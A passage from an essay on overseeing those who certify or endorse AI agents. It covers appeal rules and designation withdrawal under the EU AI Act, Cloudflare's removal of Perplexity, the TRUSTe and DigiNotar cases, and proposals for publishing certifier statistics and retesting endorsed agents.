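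Article 44 requires an appeal procedure but doesn't specify how long an appeal may take or whether the certificate remains valid in the meantime. Cloudflare's rules leave even more to the endorser's discretion. Cloudflare's test of Perplexity was fairly persuasive, partly because the company ran the same test on ChatGPT, but a less careful investigation could have led to the same removal without outside review.

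Appeals protect operators, but they don't protect customers from a lenient endorser, because an operator won't appeal against a pass. TRUSTe's members, for example, had no reason to complain about missed reviews. Someone else has to check the endorser. The FTC did check TRUSTe, but its order came about nine years after the first missed reviews. In the meantime, the FTC had relied partly on such seals as an alternative to stricter regulation.

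Under the EU AI Act, a notified body can issue certificates only after a member state designates it, and the state can later suspend or withdraw the designation. If the state fails to act against an unfit body, the European Commission can withdraw the designation itself under Article 37. Under Article 36, a body whose designation is suspended or withdrawn must tell the affected providers within 10 days. The national authority must also assess the effect on existing certificates and order the body to suspend or withdraw any that it should not have issued. Both articles are reproduced in the edition of the Act by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm.

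Properly issued certificates can remain valid for nine months after the issuing body's designation is withdrawn, if the authorities confirm that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. This gives certificate holders more time than DigiNotar's customers, who had to replace their certificates at once, but it depends on another body having the capacity to take over.

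For endorsements outside the EU's system, an overseer could start with simpler measures, such as Edelman's proposal that regulators publish complaints about certified companies or require certifiers to do so. An overseer of testing laboratories could also publish how many agents each laboratory tested and how many endorsements it refused, suspended and revoked, and could retest a random sample of the agents that passed. A laboratory that revokes few endorsements may be lenient, or the agents it endorsed may be good. Retesting could show which is true, and would also make a laboratory more likely to be caught if it kept a false endorsement in force.
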